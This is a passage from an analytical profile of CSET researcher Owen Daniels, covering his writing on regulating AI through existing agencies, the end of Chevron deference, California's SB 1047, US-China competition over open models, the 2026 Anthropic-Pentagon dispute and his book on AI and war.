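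Daniels and Murdick also discuss a drawback of flexibility, regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Governments need AI companies' knowledge, but those companies want rules that protect their own position. An agency that did all the testing itself would need a large, skilled and expensive staff. They say lawmakers might accept that expense if they want to eliminate a risk, and might worry less about capture if reducing the risk is enough. They don't say which risks should be eliminated and which only reduced, although that decision would determine how much regulation their principles produce.

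Murdick and Daniels had already written for *Time* about Chinese restrictions on data. On July 11, 2024, they took their regulatory argument to *Fortune* in *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers’ efforts to regulate* (Murdick and Daniels, 2024), proposing a phased amnesty for companies that report their own incidents. They also gave more attention to competition with China, arguing that export controls on advanced chips might slow China only temporarily, so Washington should put more effort into speeding up American innovation through research funding, tax incentives and support for startups.

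The article recommends that agencies use existing powers "rather than pursuing new regulations", but it also calls for mandatory incident reporting, which would require a new rule in many industries. In April 2025, Murdick wrote another *Fortune* article, with Miriam Vogel, urging the United States to strengthen incident reporting and AI literacy (CSET, 2025).

### "Governing AI with Existing Authorities"

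The other CSET report that July, *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (2024), examined in detail what one agency could do under laws already in force. Corrigan and Daniels wrote it with Danny Hague, who worked on CSET's external affairs and strategy, and Lauren Kahn, a research analyst who had moved to a Pentagon assignment by the time it came out. They were responding partly to proposals for a new federal AI agency, such as the independent body that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 to license companies building advanced models.

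The report favored existing regulators, at least in the near term, because a new agency could take years to fund and staff. It also argued that teaching aviation experts about AI would be easier than teaching AI experts about aviation and every other industry that uses AI.

Their method is meant for an informed person without specialist knowledge. The researcher lists industries likely to adopt AI, chooses one, and identifies particular uses within it. The researcher then finds the responsible department, the office within it, and the laws that give that office its powers. Comparing those powers with the likely uses of AI shows what the office can already regulate and which powers are missing. An official could also work in the other direction, starting from an agency's powers.

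Corrigan and colleagues applied this to commercial aviation, where automation was already common and researchers had studied its problems. In air traffic control, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the authority to develop and test new systems, set procedures and study how computer advice affects controllers. For equipment on board, it has two strong powers. Commercial aircraft cannot legally fly without a certificate from the FAA, and the agency licenses pilots and approves their training. Corrigan and colleagues concluded that the FAA probably needed no further legal authority over AI on aircraft, and that its powers over air traffic control were also broad enough, perhaps with some amendments.

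The FAA mostly lacked the means to use those powers well. Its process for approving software required programs to give the same result every time and engineers to trace each requirement through the system. Many machine learning systems could not meet these conditions. The process also did not cover the quality of training data. Pilots and controllers would need training on AI's limits and on people's tendency to defer to automated advice, which Daniels had discussed in his article on the OODA loop. The agency did not appear to employ enough AI experts to make these changes, and there were no common standards for testing the safety of AI systems.

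Existing rules can cause problems when applied to new technology. Under a 2021 FAA order, for example, air traffic controllers should prefer automated procedures when workload and equipment allow. Corrigan and colleagues note that the order may be relevant to AI. If it were applied unchanged to an AI tool, it would encourage controllers to rely on the tool before anyone had established when the tool fails.

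The problems with Boeing's 737 Max suggest that finding the legal authority to regulate is easier than using it well. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after Boeing made a flight control system harder for pilots to override without giving them adequate notice or training. The FAA had the authority to certify the aircraft and approve the training throughout. The paper discusses the crashes as a failure to plan for how pilots and machines work together, and separately reports criticism that the FAA supervised its outside certifiers poorly.

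Aviation is also a favorable example because it has one main regulator, which must approve aircraft before anyone uses them. The authors conceded that some chatbots, by contrast, may not clearly fall under any agency. They expected other regulators to find similar powers of their own, but one industry with unusually strict rules is weak evidence for that. They could also point to the Department of Health and Human Services, which had reviewed its own laws after a 2019 executive order and found many that could apply to AI.

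### The end of Chevron deference

On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court made it riskier for agencies to apply old laws to new technology when it ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means. The New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference* explains that for 40 years, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, courts had accepted an agency's interpretation of such a law if it was reasonable.

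Some observers reached the opposite conclusion to Daniels and his co-authors. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #71* (2024) that it was now much harder to "muddle through" with existing laws while learning more about AI. The Center for AI Policy's *Supreme Court’s Chevron Ruling Underscores the Need for Clear Congressional Action* (2024) called on Congress to act. Brookings' *As technology races forward* describes an earlier obstacle, a 2022 case about power plant emissions in which the Supreme Court required an agency to show "clear congressional authorization" rather than a merely plausible reading of the law.

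Corrigan and Daniels responded in August 2024 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don’t Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*. They acknowledged that the ruling's effects were unclear but argued that existing powers might now be "even more practical", because agencies would not use scarce resources on new regulatory processes that companies could challenge in court. They made a similar case in FedScoop's *AI won’t pause for the election, and AI regulation shouldn’t either*. With Congress divided and an election approaching, they did not expect comprehensive AI legislation before 2025.

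Their answer is convincing for the FAA. The law they quote makes the agency responsible for minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines and appliances, whether or not they contain AI. *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give an agency this kind of discretion, so the FAA would not have to rely on an ambiguous phrase. An agency with a vaguer law would have a weaker case and could lose in court if it stretched an old consumer protection law to cover a new AI product.

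The reply is also stronger for enforcing existing rules than for writing new ones. Corrigan and colleagues had found that the FAA needed to change its software approval process and training requirements. Binding changes of that kind usually require new rules, which companies can challenge in court. A new law from Congress would be legally safer than enforcing old rules or writing new ones, but Corrigan and Daniels had good reason to doubt that Congress would pass one.

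### California's SB 1047

Mowshowitz thought the ruling also weakened the argument against leaving AI regulation to the states. California's legislature was then considering SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most powerful models guard against catastrophic harm. Daniels had written about the bill in the *Bulletin* in June 2024, in "California AI bill becomes a lightning rod—for safety advocates and developers alike".

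The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required developers to take safety measures and report incidents. According to CSET, Daniels described the difficulty of moving from voluntary commitments to mandatory rules. He set out supporters' view that the bill was a necessary step and critics' fear that it would stifle innovation. In its summary, CSET describes the article as an analysis of that debate and does not attribute a position on the bill to him.

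His work with Murdick a month later suggests how he might have judged parts of the bill. They favored mandatory incident reporting, which the bill included. But they also warned that future advances might need less computing power, which is a reason not to use a fixed computing threshold, since a dangerous model could fall below it.

Before lawmakers amended the bill over the summer, it would have created a new division of state government to issue guidance and receive developers' certifications, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final version in September, objecting partly that it regulated models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. Corrigan and Daniels had made a related point about federal rules in August, writing that good governance depends as much on how people use AI as on the technology itself.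 According to a later Carnegie Endowment article (2024), Newsom did not deny in his veto message that the bill was a serious attempt to govern the most powerful future systems.

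## Associate director of analysis: open models, the Pentagon's AI disputes and a book (late 2024 to 2026)

CSET promoted Daniels to associate director of analysis between August 2024, when he still appeared in print as a Marshall fellow, and July 2025, when CSET used the new title in a notice about a BBC interview. He leads the center's work on AI governance and, according to the Atlantic Council, helps shape the analysis team's portfolio.

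The Atlantic Council, his former employer, also lists him as a nonresident senior fellow in its Forward Defense program. He sits on the advisory board of a Virginia Tech study called the Typology of Research on Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle Security, a role only CSET mentions. He is also studying for a master's degree in public policy at Georgetown's McCourt School. Tech Policy Press described him as a candidate for the degree in August 2025, as did CSET in June 2026, when it also listed the other two roles as current.

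In early 2025 Daniels was still writing mainly about governance. Before the Paris AI summit that February, he and his CSET colleagues Mia Hoffmann and Mina Narayanan asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whether the meeting would set a unified approach to governing AI or "just be another conference". The doubt in their headline was reasonable, since the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the closing declaration, though dozens of countries, including China, did. He and Hoffmann then wrote for Tech Policy Press about the European Union's changing role in AI policy.

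### Open models as soft power

From July 2025 his main subject was competition with China over open models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The company that runs a closed model such as ChatGPT sets the price and can cut users off.

Daniels and Hanna Dohmen, a senior research analyst at CSET who studies the semiconductor supply chain and US-China technology competition, published "China's Overlooked AI Strategy" in *Foreign Affairs* that month. At the time, Washington was relying heavily on export controls, and American companies kept most of their best models closed. Daniels and Dohmen were more concerned with whose models the rest of the world would adopt.

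Their argument begins with cost and control. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had released models that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, and developers in poorer countries could adapt them for local industries. Eberly's *How China’s Global AI Expansion Is Threatening U.S. Tech Dominance*, which draws on their article, reports that DeepSeek's R1 had 97 million active users by April 2025. Alibaba and Huawei were also expanding their cloud services in Latin America, Southeast Asia and Africa, which gave local developers somewhere to run the models.

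PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans* quotes Daniels and Dohmen as writing that China "could win international goodwill" and come to look like a benefactor by sharing AI's benefits in this way. They warned that the United States could lose "key strategic leverage in emerging technology diplomacy" in important regions, even if its companies still had the best models.

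Daniels added a point about diplomacy three weeks later in a short comment for *China's Soft Power Tools and Whether They Work* (Daniels, Repnikova and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert comments in *War on the Rocks*. Beijing had championed developing countries in international talks on AI, and polls showed more optimism about the technology in those countries than in rich ones. He thought China "arguably has a head start" in open models, although OpenAI had released an open model the week before.

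The weak point is the claim that adoption gives China leverage. A downloaded model keeps working whatever Beijing does, so giving away weights creates goodwill but little dependence. Sharma (2026) offers a possible answer in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, which is that China gives away the weights and sells the technology around them. That works only if users also buy Chinese cloud services or hardware, and they can instead run the model on their own servers or an American company's.

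Daniels and Dohmen turned the argument into policy advice in a paper for RAND, the research organization whose wargame he had cited in 2021. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) came out on March 26. They compared the AI action plans that both governments had issued the previous July. Both plans called for open models, which was a change for the United States, and the authors treated national security as only one part of a broader rivalry. They recommended that Washington do three things:

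- give stronger support to open models and the developers who build on them
- recalibrate its export controls
- create incentives for companies to adopt permissive licenses

Licenses matter because a model can be free to download but still restricted in use. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which permits almost anything, including commercial use. Meta's license for its Llama models required the largest companies to ask permission. If two models are equally good, a developer has a reason to prefer the one with fewer conditions.

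Export controls involve a harder trade-off. Keeping advanced chips from China may slow its military, but other countries may turn to Chinese suppliers if the rules also make American technology hard for them to buy. Any recalibration has to weigh both effects.

### Adoption and the gap by late 2026

Chinese open models have stayed close to the best American systems. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by several months or more. Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July, and Sharma reports that independent measures placed it within one generation of that frontier.

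American companies have invested less in open models. OpenAI and Google now offer some, but Scientific American reports that they reserve their most capable systems for services they control. The American start-up Thinking Machines released its first open model, Inkling, only in July 2026, so Daniels's remark about a head start still holds. A lag of several months behind the best closed models would hardly matter to a health ministry that wants to summarize patient records in a local language.

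The figures on adoption also mostly support him. RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* found that the Chinese share of global visits to language model websites rose from 3 to 13 percent in two months, mostly because of DeepSeek. The gains were largest in developing countries and countries with close ties to China, as Daniels and Dohmen would have expected. But visits to American models kept growing. Chinese models cost a sixth to a quarter as much as American ones, but most users don't notice because companies in both countries offer free versions. Low prices probably matter more to developers, who pay for heavy use, than to the public.

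The shift has been larger among developers. Just Security reported in August 2026 that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the previous year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Developers had built more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare.

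Download counts include many people who never build a product with the model, and OpenRouter's figures overrepresent developers who like to switch between models, since large companies often buy directly from one supplier. None of the figures measures goodwill toward China or how governments behave in negotiations, which is what Daniels and Dohmen were predicting.

In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed*, this was the first time the government had controlled a leading AI model itself rather than the chips it runs on. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports in *Model Panic* that both models went down worldwide for 18 days, and argues that the episode helped Chinese developers. The controls gave foreign customers a new reason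 to prefer models they can download, since a company running one would not have lost access. The order came three months after the RAND paper and strengthens its case for rethinking export controls.

China may not keep its models open either. In July, CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, described a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that included barring public release. Beijing later announced draft export controls, which CNAS read as a sign that China might be moving away from open models.

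These discussions suggest that "strategy" may not be the right word. Daniels wrote that China "appears intent" on embedding its technology in developing countries. The record also fits a simpler account, in which companies opened their models for commercial reasons and officials liked the diplomatic results but worried about giving too much away. The advice to Washington holds either way, because American developers would still face strong free competitors. That advice has also gained supporters with an interest in the outcome. An open letter on Microsoft's website in August (Microsoft 2026) called for a strong American open ecosystem, and Microsoft rents out the computers on which many open models run.

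### Anthropic, the Pentagon and Iran

Daniels also commented more often in the news. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to let the military use the company's technology without restriction. Amodei would not allow the mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that fire without human involvement, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Officials threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, or designate the company a supply chain risk.

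Daniels told the Associated Press that Anthropic's competitors had accepted the Pentagon's policy of using models for all lawful purposes, "so the company's bargaining power here is limited". He added that Anthropic risked losing influence over how the department adopted AI. *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* (Klepper, O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) also quoted him as saying that military AI "is already a reality and it is not going away".

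An earlier version of the story, carried by the Florida television station WFTV, included a longer comment from Daniels. He said the risks are greater on the battlefield than in back-office work because they involve lethal force or even nuclear arms. He added that military users knew this and "have been thinking about mitigation for almost a decade".

He was probably right about the long run but too pessimistic about the short run. Claude was then the only model the military used for its most sensitive work, and a defense official told Axios that the Pentagon's problem was that "they are that good". That advantage was already shrinking. A senior Pentagon official said that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was ready for classified settings and that other companies were close, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company’s AI tech*.

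Daniels did not mention in these comments that Anthropic could also go to court. The Pentagon did designate the company a supply chain risk, and on March 26 a federal judge granted it a preliminary injunction in the dispute, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

*Decoding Intentions*, which Daniels had co-written earlier, suggests another way to view the refusal. It explains that a promise becomes credible when keeping it requires a sacrifice. Anthropic had stated its limits publicly and then risked a large contract to maintain them, which is better evidence of its intentions than a policy document. Daniels's published comments concern the harm to the company. In the Atlantic Council's *Daniels quoted in CNN article on the Anthropic safety saga* (2026), which paraphrases another interview, he names lost trust among customers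 as a major near-term consequence. Some customers might equally have trusted the company more because of the refusal.

In March he went on Fox News to discuss the war with Iran, after the US military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" there and said that humans made the final decisions. CSET's notice of the interview gives the topic but does not quote him. The military's assurance does not address how much time the human has to review the machine's proposals, a question he and Williams had raised in 2020.

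### *AI and the Future of War*

Polity Press scheduled *AI and the Future of War* (Daniels, 2026) for November 27, 2026. That date comes from bookseller listings for advance orders, which don't confirm that the book came out on time. The book is 256 pages, much longer than anything else he has published on the subject. The account below is based on the publisher's description, which is marketing copy and may simplify the argument.

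The description's main claim is that "AI is not yet revolutionizing warfare, and that isn't necessarily a bad thing." Militaries are using AI for purposes that people foresaw long ago, including Cold War technologists who wrongly expected those uses to reshape war in their own time. This continues the argument of his 2022 prize paper about AI and reconnaissance-strike. According to the description, AI has not yet fundamentally changed war because people and machines are hard to combine into effective teams, and because battlefields change too quickly for AI systems to cope with easily.

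The second half of the claim gets more attention than it did in 2022. If the revolution has not happened, governments still have time to build AI systems they can control and agree on how to use them responsibly. The description calls this window "narrowing" and warns that AI could otherwise become "the threat we all fear".

### Testing the claim against 2026

Daniels's definition of a revolution requires new ways of fighting and organizing, not just heavy use of AI. The US military's disclosures about Iran fit his view, since the tools it described support human decisions. Anthony King, a scholar of war, independently reached a similar conclusion in *AI, Automation, and War* (2025). He studied how armed forces had used AI over a decade and found that it was not going to replace human commanders and combatants.

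The most visible change in the fighting around Iran came from cheap drones. Gulf states used fighter jets and costly missiles to intercept large numbers of them, and the United States deployed LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed, according to articles that CSET lists. These drones may revolutionize the economics of air defense. But a basic Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch, and it is effective because it is cheap and numerous. The belief that drones are transforming war is therefore compatible with Daniels's view of AI.

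Critics can reply that his definition makes the claim almost impossible to disprove. Finding and striking targets is a large part of modern warfare, so he could describe nearly every improvement as the completion of an old idea. At some point, greater speed also changes how command works, even if the organization chart stays the same. If software proposes targets faster than any staff can examine them, officers may still approve each strike without really choosing it.

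In 2022, Daniels found no American military organization that had changed because of AI. Whether the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would count as such a change depends on what it is allowed to do. It would resemble what Admiral Moffett built for naval aviation if it trains units, writes doctrine and offers officers a career, but not if it mainly coordinates purchases.

Cyberwarfare is the most serious problem for the claim. The obstacles in the publisher's description mostly affect fighting in the physical world, and they matter much less when software attacks software. Lawfare warned in July 2026 that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos could, if its safeguards failed, give a hostile actor real advantages against financial systems and infrastructure. Daniels had allowed for this, since his articles of 2022 and 2023 named cyberwarfare among the fields that AI might transform.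 No such attack has yet decided a war, so "not yet" remains defensible, though it is much easier to defend for combat on land, at sea and in the air than for conflict as a whole.

The slow pace of diplomacy is relevant to his warning about the narrowing window. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade and have now decided to draft rules. But the talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a text, and the United States has generally preferred nonbinding measures. Armed forces can keep fielding new systems during the negotiations.
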